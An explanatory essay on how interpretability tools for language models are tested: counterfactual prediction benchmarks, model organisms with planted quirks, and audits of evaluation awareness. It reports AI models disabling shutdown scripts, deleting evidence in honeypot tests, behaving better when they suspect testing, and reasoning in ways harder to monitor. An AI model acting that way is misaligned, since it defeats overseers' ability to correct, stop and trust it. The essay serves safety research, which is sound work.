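Precision doesn't show that an explanation was useful, because the reader might have guessed the answer anyway. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore collects one prediction before the predictor sees the explanation and one after. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two phases with both people and language models as predictors. Karvonen's team similarly compared agents with and without a tool, so its result measures uplift.

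### From an odd response to a checked claim

The team built a pipeline called CHIVE, which finds and investigates odd behaviour in four steps.

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that another model can use to check whether any single response shows the behaviour.
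3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how much the behaviour's frequency has changed. It usually runs 10 to 15 such experiments.
4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the team discards investigations with low scores.

One investigation concerned how Google's Gemma 3 27B interpreted a short function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down, and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, the result lies between 2 and 11, because the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30. The names "max" and "min" had apparently led it to treat the first number as an upper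 limit.

Each experiment can be turned into a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The team labelled a claim true if the measured shift was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. It dropped claims with shifts in between, because chance variation could easily have put them on the wrong side of the 30-point threshold. The table applies this rule to some of the Gemma experiments.

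| Edit | Responses with the error | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | True |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% | Dropped |
| Rename the parameters "upper" and "lower" | 57% | Dropped |
| Add a comment on what each parameter does | 73% | False |
| Show the function without the surrounding code | 93% | False |

The false claims are hard to dismiss at a glance, since the investigating agent chose to test each one. The labels also don't depend on the agent's opinion, because the team scored only predictions about measured results. It didn't count the agent's written explanations as correct answers, though it found many of them compelling.

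It then removed claims whose mechanism was vague, whose edits changed several things at once, or whose results a second agent couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 of 4,433 claims about Gemma and 1,497 of 4,041 about Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from Alibaba. Such heavy filtering could have biased the comparison, but the tools gave no uplift on the unfiltered Gemma claims either.

### No uplift from any of the tools

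In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the tool conditions, it could first make up to five requests. It could ask an activation oracle a question about part of the conversation, or pick up to 32 positions in the text and get either the autoencoder's description of each activation or the labels of the 15 most active SAE features.

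The table gives the AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separated true claims about Gemma from false ones. The team repeated the experiment with two other predictors to check whether the result was specific to Claude.

| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
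| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Scores were slightly lower with each tool than without it, and Gemini did much worse with two of the tools. The tools didn't help Claude on Qwen3-8B either.

To get better results from the tools, the team varied the number of requests and positions, and let Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions for each tool. For short conversations, it gave the predictor the autoencoder's description of every position at once. It also trained new oracles for Qwen3-8B on data similar to that of Bauer and colleagues, whose improved oracle had outperformed a text-only baseline on their own tests once it received about 50 activations. The tools still did not improve the predictions. In the experiments that varied requests and positions, the differences in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and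 every confidence interval included zero. A very small benefit is still possible, but a large one is unlikely with these tools on these claims.

### Descriptions without causes

The predictors did use the tools' output. In the randomNum example, the autoencoder described one activation as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the agent identify the names as the cause.

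In another case, Gemma had to look up a Twitch streamer's goals, but the user hadn't named a streamer. Gemma chose the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing that default would have changed Gemma's choice. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were about listing famous streamers, so the agent concluded that the default didn't matter and lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32. Without the autoencoder, the agent had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

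Each claim links a feature of the prompt to a behaviour. The tools' output almost always described both, but both were usually visible in the conversation already. The agent lacked the connection between them. The team used a judge to search the autoencoder's descriptions for explicit statements that the feature caused the behaviour, and found one for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). The figure was still only 1.2% when the judge read the descriptions of every position, so the agent's choice of positions wasn't the main reason.

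The judge found at least one vaguer clue for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so these clues contained some information. But adding them to the predictions from the conversation alone raised the AUROC by just 0.001, which suggests that the agent could already get the same information by reading the conversation.

The autoencoder also made the agent more sceptical. When the autoencoder's output changed the agent's answer, the agent usually switched to predicting that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so testing only on false claims would have made the tool look useful.

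The missing connection may be due to training, which doesn't require an autoencoder or an oracle to identify what caused a response. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that developers also validate released autoencoders by the same reconstruction score they train on. Information about the cause could be in the activations, in which case training on CHIVE's data might help the tools extract it. Finding the cause could instead require access to the weights or to circuits, which none of the three tools examines.

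### The traces of narrow training

A planted flaw is different because it often activates concepts unrelated to the prompt. If a model's secret word is "gold", a concept of gold may be active when the model starts to answer a question about the weather. An auditor can find the secret by looking for concepts that don't appear in the prompt. That strategy doesn't work for the randomNum error, because two words in the prompt cause it.

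In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed how strong these traces can be. They studied 33 model organisms made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from invented documents. The others included models trained on bad advice, models that hid a secret word, and one that developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

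They ran each model organism and its original on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and computed

d_j = average of (activation in the model organism − activation in the original)

for each of the first five positions *j*, at a middle layer. If training had changed only how the model responds to certain topics, *d* should contain little about those topics, since the text had nothing to do with them. But when the researchers translated *d* into words, between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the training data. When they steered with *d*, the models wrote text that resembled that data. Asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the cat-loving model started writing about cats.

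They then gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained to do. A black-box agent could only send prompts to the model organism and the original model.

| Agent | Broad topic right | Specific details right |
|---|---|---|
| With activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

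"Broad topic right" is a lenient standard. For a model trained to have false beliefs about baking, the agent passed if it identified cake baking as the subject of the training, even if it couldn't name any of the false beliefs. The method also needs the original model for comparison.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes whatever the text is about. To test this, they replaced the model organism's activation along the direction *d* with the original model's value. Three models became worse at predicting their training documents, as expected, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text.

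Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few or no traces. Adding unrelated text to the narrow training data also weakened the traces, even with only one unrelated document for every ten relevant ones. When the amounts were equal, the agent's average grade fell below the level for the broad topic, although some models also learned the false facts less well.

Such traces may partly explain why white-box tools in AuditBench helped most on models trained only on documents about the flaw, though those models also differed from the rest in other ways.

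### The model organism lottery

Mixing in unrelated data was a less reliable remedy than it first appeared. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 model organisms from two models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. Each model organism had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

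The researchers planted each quirk in seven ways. Six used example conversations, invented documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, more realistic method, they altered part of the data from one stage of OLMo's original training and repeated that stage, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else.

A model that shows its quirk more often may be easier to audit for that reason alone. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, usually within six percentage points of the realistic version. They also trained 96 "student" models, which learned a quirk only by imitating the answers of another model that had it. The table shows how often an investigator identified the quirk from an activation oracle's answers about unrelated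 prompts.

| How the model got its quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, realistic method | 10.8% |
| Imitating a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

The average for all students was 16.3%. The same tool can look fairly good or almost useless on models that behave alike. This may be because the original training data had an unnatural style that left a trace, while the students learned the quirk only from another model's ordinary answers.

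Adding unrelated data clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, clearly raised it in two, and made little difference in the other four. The ranking of the training methods also changed from one quirk to another, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Shuffling the order of the training data had little effect, so the differences probably weren't due to chance in training. These are very small models with trivial quirks, and larger models may behave differently.

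Realistic model organisms can be easier to audit than unrealistic ones, so the existing scores can't be treated as upper limits. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) measured how much general ability each model had lost during training and reran some of the audits on 19 of these models. The logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had stayed closer to the original, with a correlation of 0.76 between its performance and the model's score on a general knowledge test. They also trained models to make biased medical decisions. Models that had kept more medical skill revealed more about racial bias, but models that had kept more of their ability to chat revealed less about gender bias. These are only correlations, but because they run in different directions, it is hard to know how to correct an auditing score for an unrealistic model.

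### Two tests of usefulness

Auditing games and CHIVE therefore lead to different conclusions about the value of the same kinds of tool. Both score a tool on a task, so the difference doesn't show that a faithful tool was useless or that a useful tool was unfaithful. An auditor in a game looks for what is strange about a model, and a tool that lists the concepts in the model's activations may reveal something that isn't in the conversation. CHIVE's predictor has to identify which part of a prompt led to a response, and such a list mostly repeats the prompt.

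CHIVE's score is also evidence about whether explanations are faithful to the causes of behaviour, since an explanation that identifies the real cause should help someone predict what happens when that cause is removed. An explanation can be faithful in this sense without describing the mechanism inside the model. For example, "Gemma is misled by the parameter names" could be true whichever attention heads and layers produce the error. The tools could also have described the activations correctly and still failed, since a correct description need not mention what the activation causes.

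The team concedes several limits:

- **Read-only access.** Predictors couldn't steer the model or patch its activations, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The result therefore doesn't cover tools that work by intervention.
- **An unknown ceiling.** Some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them, so a score of 0.81 might be close to the best possible.
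- **A question with an easier answer.** Anyone who can prompt the model can run the edit and see what happens. The test is only a proxy for cases where no such experiment is possible.

The team also trained models to predict how edits would affect the models' own behaviour. On the unfiltered claims, these models did slightly better than Opus 4.8 working from the conversation alone, by 0.015 for Qwen3-8B and 0.033 for a much larger Qwen model. So there was at least a little room for improvement on those claims.

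The third limit is more serious because it affects which behaviours the test can include. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the paper, Marks calls it a fair test and says the result lowered his opinion of the tools. But he never expected them to be most useful where editing the prompt gives the answer. He has more hope for cases where black-box methods struggle, such as a model that behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. In their summary, the team add that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, and that more sophisticated ones might have clearer representations. They still regard failure on simple, checkable cases as a discouraging sign for harder ones.

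A reader of the forum post suggested another explanation, that some of these behaviours may be habits learned from patterns in the training data, with little internal processing for a tool to detect. For instance, Qwen3-8B always picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of shows when that show was listed first, but in only 4 of 30 responses when it was listed last. If lists in the training data usually start with the best item, the model may have learned to favour the first.

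### Asking the model itself

A second study of ordinary behaviour also found that reading the conversation worked better than using an activation oracle. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares ways of detecting when Qwen3.6-27B misbehaves, for example by changing a moral judgement to please the user or claiming to have run code that it never ran. The average AUROC was 0.796 for an activation oracle and 0.828 for a more capable model that read the conversation.

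The paper's own method scored 0.907. It trains Qwen to answer questions about its conversations in a separate role, the "observer", which uses the same weights and can draw on everything Qwen computed while answering the user. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, which the paper presents as evidence that access to Qwen's internals helps. But both did much worse than the outside model that had no such training, so something other than lack of access may have lowered their scores. When the observer and the outside model could reason before answering, they did about equally well.

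Karvonen's team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of edits. They trained each model on equal numbers of claims about itself and about the other model. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it.

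## What counts as evidence when nobody knows the right answer?

Auditing games have a known answer, and Karvonen's team could get one by editing a prompt. Neither approach works for some of the questions that matter most before a release, such as whether a model behaved well in a safety test only because it suspected it was being tested. Nobody can score a tool's answers to these questions directly for faithfulness or usefulness, so auditors have to combine several weaker kinds of evidence. Anthropic has published work of this kind from its audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

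### Why did Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave so well?

Developers publish a *system card* with a new model to report how they tested it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a test with 100 *honeypots*, invented scenarios that give the model an opportunity to do something unethical. In one, company emails reveal that a scan may soon uncover the model's misconduct, and a maintenance window would let it delete the files without leaving a record. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions, such as deleting evidence, in about 11% of the scenarios, while Sonnet 4.5 took none.

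But Sonnet 4.5 also wrote more than 80% of the time that the scenario looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model externally, couldn't rule out that this *evaluation awareness* partly explained the model's low rates of deception. If so, the model might behave worse in real use. To test this, Anthropic tried to suppress the awareness with 14 steering vectors.

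| Source of the vectors | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features that became more active on misalignment tests during training | 4 | "Fake or suspicious content", "Rationalism and AI safety" |
| SAE features found in less systematic ways | 6 | "Fictional / hypothetical", "Living in a simulation or dream" |
| Differences between two prompts | 4 | "The following is a fictional scenario" minus "The following is a real scenario" |

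For the last group, the researchers ran the model on both prompts and subtracted one final activation from the other. They then steered away from each vector at every position in the text. They adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest effect that left the model coherent, and excluded garbled responses.

All 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. Some also made it misbehave, and the table shows the highest rates.

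| Test | Mentions of testing, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Highest rate with steering | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, most vectors either led to misaligned actions at a rate between 1% and 5% or had no effect on them. The research test had only 50 prompts, so "a few percent" means one or a few responses.

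### What the controls rule out

Steering can damage a model, and a damaged model might misbehave whatever the vector represents. Anthropic therefore repeated the honeypot experiment with ten random SAE features at the same strength. The random features reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions, so neither general damage nor chance is likely to explain an 8–9% rate of misaligned actions.

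This control works better for the SAE features than for the four vectors made from prompts, which Anthropic did not scale to the same length. One of those four produced the card's main honeypot example, in which the steered model deleted the incriminating files without first reasoning about the deletion. This was unusual for its misbehaviour on such tests, and Anthropic accepts that the steering may have impaired the model's reasoning here.

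The controls also can't show what the vectors represent. A model that recognises an email as fake should be less likely to follow its instructions, whether or not it is in a test. Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" could therefore remove a defence that also works in real use. Anthropic couldn't rule out a related possibility, that its vectors mixed evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, but thought it unlikely because neither the prompts nor the features refer to good or bad conduct.

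### Is 8% the real rate?

The steering result doesn't mean Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave 8% of the time if it believed a scenario was real. The rate depends on the vector and the strength, and there is no reason to treat the highest of 14 results as the true one. Steering can also work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov and colleagues showed with GPT-2.

Anthropic checked for this by looking at the model without steering. It collected ten responses to each honeypot from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version mentioned a test too often. Among the responses that didn't mention one, the four features that had grown during training predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance. They predicted even less well when the researchers measured them on the prompt alone. The features therefore probably play some part in ordinary behaviour,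 but they leave most of the variation unexplained. This is closer to a test of faithfulness than the steering experiment was, and the result is much less striking.

Even if awareness did improve the model's behaviour, the model may not have been trying to fool anyone. Anthropic suggests that noticing a test might remind it of its ethical principles. Training also seems to have improved the model in other ways. When steered, the earlier version sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4, but the final version never did on the same honeypots. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness, and that Anthropic needed more realistic tests. The evidence supports these conclusions, but Anthropic says it doesn't yet understand the mechanism.

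### Changing the prompt instead

A researcher can also study evaluation awareness without examining a model's internals, by telling the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to a honeypot prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%). The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

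In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found that telling an agent it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Giving it the correct objective and giving it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. A model's belief about what a test measures may therefore matter more than its belief that it is being tested, and Anthropic's vectors don't separate these beliefs.

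Prompting takes far fewer resources than steering, but it is better at creating suspicion than removing it. Sonnet 4.5 already remarked on testing in most of the honeypots, so a sentence about testing would tell it little, and a sentence insisting that the scenario was real might make it more suspicious. Steering can reduce suspicion. Researchers can test how well it does so on models with a known answer, such as the ones that *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training to act differently under evaluation.

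### Four explanations from natural language autoencoders

In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the researchers already had a hypothesis. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English, can also suggest new hypotheses. They present four case studies in which the autoencoder pointed to the cause of something Claude Opus 4.6 did. Two began during the model's pre-release audit.

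Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt gave any plausible clue, and well before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They also counted mentions of languages in the descriptions of five conversations, each with a different language. The language of the eventual reply appeared persistently, while other foreign languages hardly appeared at all. This led them to suspect that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

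The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on that earlier result. The researchers checked this with an *attribution graph*, which uses gradients to estimate how SAE features affect an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for the tool's 92. The autoencoder's descriptions also mentioned deception, but only when the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

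**A planned rhyme.** The researchers had only partly managed to steer the "rabbit" couplet towards "mouse". Lindsey and colleagues had already found the same kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the autoencoder repeated a known result on a new model. A more precise intervention, which replaced the whole activation instead of adding a vector, failed on Opus 4.6. But it worked consistently on Haiku with an autoencoder trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan.

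Opus 4.6 sometimes calculated the right answer to a problem, such as 24, but kept writing a wrong one, such as 48. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised problems with incorrect answers, and they used the autoencoder to investigate this.

The faulty training data is the most independent evidence, because the researchers found it without reading any activations. But they would have to retrain the model without that data to show that it caused the problem. The attribution graph tests the path from the remembered answer to the output, but it relies on SAE features that have their own errors.

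In a fifth experiment, the system prompt contained code that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. This is good evidence that this part of the description captured something the model used, because the edit didn't tell the model to write an odd number. In the rhyme experiment, the vector might merely have promoted the word "mouse". However, the even-number behaviour is fragile, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

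### Could someone have guessed the causes?

In an appendix to *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen's team asks whether the autoencoder was needed to come up with these explanations. They described each behaviour without giving its cause, then asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 for their five best hypotheses, ten times each. Both models finished training before the autoencoder paper appeared, so they couldn't have memorised its findings. A third model judged which guess, if any, matched the published cause. The table shows how many of the ten attempts succeeded.

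| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignored calculator | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planned rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Persistent wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time for every behaviour and both models. An auditor without access to activations could therefore have reached much the same starting hypotheses with very little effort.

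This check warrants caution. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, and may have emphasised the relevant details without meaning to. Opus 4.5 may also have learned about planned rhymes from the earlier work on Haiku. Four published examples can't show how often the autoencoder suggests something nobody would have guessed.

A list of guesses also contains less information than the autoencoder gave. It doesn't show how early the model began to represent Russian, which is what made the researchers suspect the training data. But Karvonen's team expects that a leading model could usually produce an approximately correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, the harder job is to decide which guess is true. The team's main experiment tested tools on a task closer to that job, and the tools gave no uplift. In Anthropic's case studies, too, much of the decisive evidence came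 from sources other than the tools, such as the search of the training data.

The team accepts that autoencoders could still suggest useful hypotheses in other work, such as scanning many conversations for anything unusual before anyone has noticed a behaviour to describe.

### Measuring a belief that nobody can observe

Evaluation awareness is a clear case where the auditor already has a hypothesis and needs to know whether it is true. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model decided not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But one of the autoencoder's descriptions reads "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

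Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't check this against the model's real belief, so they predicted how the descriptions should change if they did track it. They took 50 random positions from each response and counted the response as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They made three predictions:

- Awareness should be higher in tests than in real use. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. In real coding sessions it was 2 out of 50, and both of those conversations were about designing evaluations.
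- Steering towards or away from evaluation awareness should raise or lower it. This happened on all six evaluations they tried.
- More realistic prompts should lower it. On eleven evaluations it fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Any of these predictions could have failed, so their success is more informative than a convincing description. But the second is partly circular because the researchers made the steering vector from a prompt about testing. A tool that reads activations should mention testing once they add that vector, whether or not the model represents the situation as a test. The other two predictions could succeed even if the autoencoder only detected text that looks like a benchmark question. None of the three shows that the model acted differently because of what the autoencoder found.

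The measure also missed awareness that the model had put in writing. On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 stated its suspicion of being tested more often than the autoencoder detected it, and even the autoencoder's descriptions of positions next to such a statement didn't mention the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare one test or condition with another. They acknowledge that asking the model a follow-up question might work, but they prefer the autoencoder because a question could prompt the model to draw new conclusions and a deceptive model might lie. These reasons are sensible, but they don't show that the autoencoder is more accurate.

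### How Anthropic hedges its findings

Anthropic presents such results cautiously. In the system card for Opus 4.6, it writes that it "experimented with" activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features. One of its risk reports lists interpretability under the heading "exploratory", next to sabotage tests and exercises with model organisms, so Anthropic treats it as one line of evidence among several. Karvonen's team also observes that in the cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 (a model from June 2026), Anthropic mostly hedges about how far to trust the tools on questions without a known answer.

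The Opus 4.6 card reports a steering result in which suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions. The card offers two interpretations. One is that Opus 4.6 might be easier to misuse in reality than in tests. The other is that reasoning about whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, and that it might do the same in real use. The blogger thezvi quotes this passage in *Claude Opus 4.6* and reasonably asks why it should be hard to find out which interpretation is right.

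By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting scores for what interpretability tools found in its audits. According to its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator examines each audit conversation with these tools, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the findings connect an internal state to something the model chose to do. For evaluation awareness, 43% of conversations reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that the card hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

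That objection matters because the score depends on a causal link. Karvonen's team searched an autoencoder's descriptions for statements that one thing caused another and found almost none. Anthropic's investigator has other evidence, but a judge could still supply a connection that the tools didn't find. The 43% is useful for comparing models that went through the same procedure, but it doesn't mean that 43% of the conversations would have gone differently without the awareness.

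### A working standard

When nobody knows the right answer, an auditor can still ask four questions about a finding. Do independent methods agree? Do controls rule out simpler explanations? Did the finding lead to a prediction that could have failed? Could a method that takes less work have produced the same result?

Agreement between methods is much weaker evidence if the methods aren't independent. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 25% chance that a model suspects a test, and a tool flags suspicion 80% of the time when it is present and 40% of the time when it isn't. One positive result raises the chance to 40%. A second from an independent tool with the same error rates raises it to 57%, but a second from a tool that always makes the same mistakes as the first leaves it at 40%. Anthropic chose some of its SAE features for Sonnet 4.5 because they pointed in similar directions to the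 vectors it had made from prompts, so similar effects from those features and vectors don't count as two separate confirmations.

The first three questions test whether an explanation is true, so they are closer to faithfulness, though how close depends on what the explanation claims. Finding faulty training data supports a claim about where a behaviour came from, but it doesn't verify each description of the model's activations. An intervention such as the "reward" and "penalty" edit tests such descriptions more directly.

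The fourth question is whether a finding is useful, and answering it requires the same comparison as measuring uplift. A finding can be accurate but not useful, or the reverse. The explanation of the ignored calculator is probably right, since the attribution graph supports it, but both models guessed it first in all ten attempts. In the language case, even an inaccurate description would have been useful if it had led the researchers to the faulty data.

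Some of the right answers can eventually be learned after a model is released. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations, whereas the usual fear is that models will behave better when they know they are being evaluated. Before release, an auditor could record two forecasts of a model's behaviour in real use, one based on an interpretability finding and one made without the tool, and later check which was more accurate. This would work for common behaviour, but not for dangerous situations that are too rare to appear in the records.

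## What are the arguments for putting tasks first, or faithfulness first?

People who put tasks first argue that safety teams need tools that work, and that researchers who measure anything else can easily fool themselves about their progress. Others put faithfulness first because a tool can work today for reasons that won't hold in a more capable or more deceptive model. The two sides also disagree about how researchers should spend their time, which is a different question from how to score a finished tool. Some of the best-known arguments bear on only one of these questions.

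### One curve for every method

Stephen Casper, one of the researchers behind the trojan experiments, thinks engineers shouldn't treat interpretability as a special category. People can learn about a model from its score on new data, an input that makes it fail, a bias in its training data or a circuit diagram, and he thinks engineers should judge them all on equal terms.

His parable starts from a real failure in 2015, when a Google image classifier labelled photos of Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice, a skilled interpretability researcher, finds the neurons and weights that seem responsible and supports her account with five types of evidence. But when someone edits the model as her account suggests, it starts labelling gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains very few photos of Black people. He suggests retraining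 on more representative data, which mostly fixes the problem.

Casper chose the ending, so the parable shows that a simple method can win, but not how often one does. One reader pointed out that Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop the classifier from labelling anything as a gorilla. That fix would get a perfect score on a task that counted only offensive labels, even though the model would be no better at recognising people. Judging every method by the same task therefore helps only if the task is well chosen.

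Another reader compared interpretability to early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars in almost every way except their promise. The comparison is a reasonable argument for funding a young method, but it doesn't help a team choose a tool for next month's release.

### From a distant goal to a proxy task

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team turned a similar attitude into a procedure in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers start from the ultimate goal that the arrival of human-level AI goes well. They then pick a more specific problem that stands in the way, called a *North Star*, and look for a proxy task they can attempt on current models. If the North Star is to stop future models from realising that they are being tested, the proxy task could be to suppress a current model's suspicion that it is being tested.

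The team checks a proxy task by asking whether success on it would convince them that they had made progress towards the North Star. Reconstruction error fails this check. A perfect SAE would be very useful, but nobody expects one, and it's unclear what a slightly lower error would let anyone do. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he had learned little from the first half of 2024, which his team spent improving such metrics, and much more once the team started asking what SAEs could do.

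Nanda wants researchers to use a proxy task because an objective result makes it harder for them to fool themselves, so their insights are more likely to be true. The task is also linked to a North Star goal, which makes the insights more likely to be useful.

A faithfulness test can also guard against self-deception, as the DeepMind team accepts. In its post, the team describes finding a hidden goal in an auditing game as a proxy task about understanding, and says a task can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention and checking the prediction. By that definition, even an interchange intervention could be a proxy task.

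This removes much of the conflict. Researchers can still study mechanisms, but the team wants them to explain how knowing a mechanism would help with a problem that matters. Even a perfect account of how GPT-2 small chooses between "Mary" and "John" would need such an explanation. The team holds work on tiny models to a higher standard because their quirks may not carry over to larger ones.

Researchers who accept proxy tasks still disagree about when to use them. According to the DeepMind post, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not very helpful during the research. His team tends to follow its curiosity until it understands what is going on. Yet the post's main example of pragmatic success, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its evaluation awareness, came from Lindsey's team. DeepMind's researchers regard that team as unusually good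 at open-ended work and don't expect most others to match it.

### Reading the model's reasoning first

The DeepMind team also recommends trying simple methods before complicated ones, even if the simple ones don't look inside the model. Its example is an investigation of why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down.

Gemini was solving maths problems at a computer terminal, where it ran a command to get each new one. It then saw a message saying that the next use of this command would lead to a shutdown, before it had finished all the problems. It could access the shutdown script from the terminal, and sometimes disabled it. Models sometimes did this even when the prompt asked them to allow the shutdown, which looks a lot like self-preservation.

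The researchers explained Gemini's behavior without examining its activations. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that Gemini was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to give the shutdown absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

The edit is good evidence that the conflicting instructions caused the behaviour, but weaker evidence about motive, since a model with a mild preference for finishing its work might also give in once the instructions were clear. The explanation may not apply to other models. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. DeepMind's team suspects that models trained for coding treat the script as a puzzle to solve, but couldn't investigate without access to the models' internals.

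Reading the reasoning also works only while models write down what matters. In his December 2026 update, Lindsey worries that models are doing this less often. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

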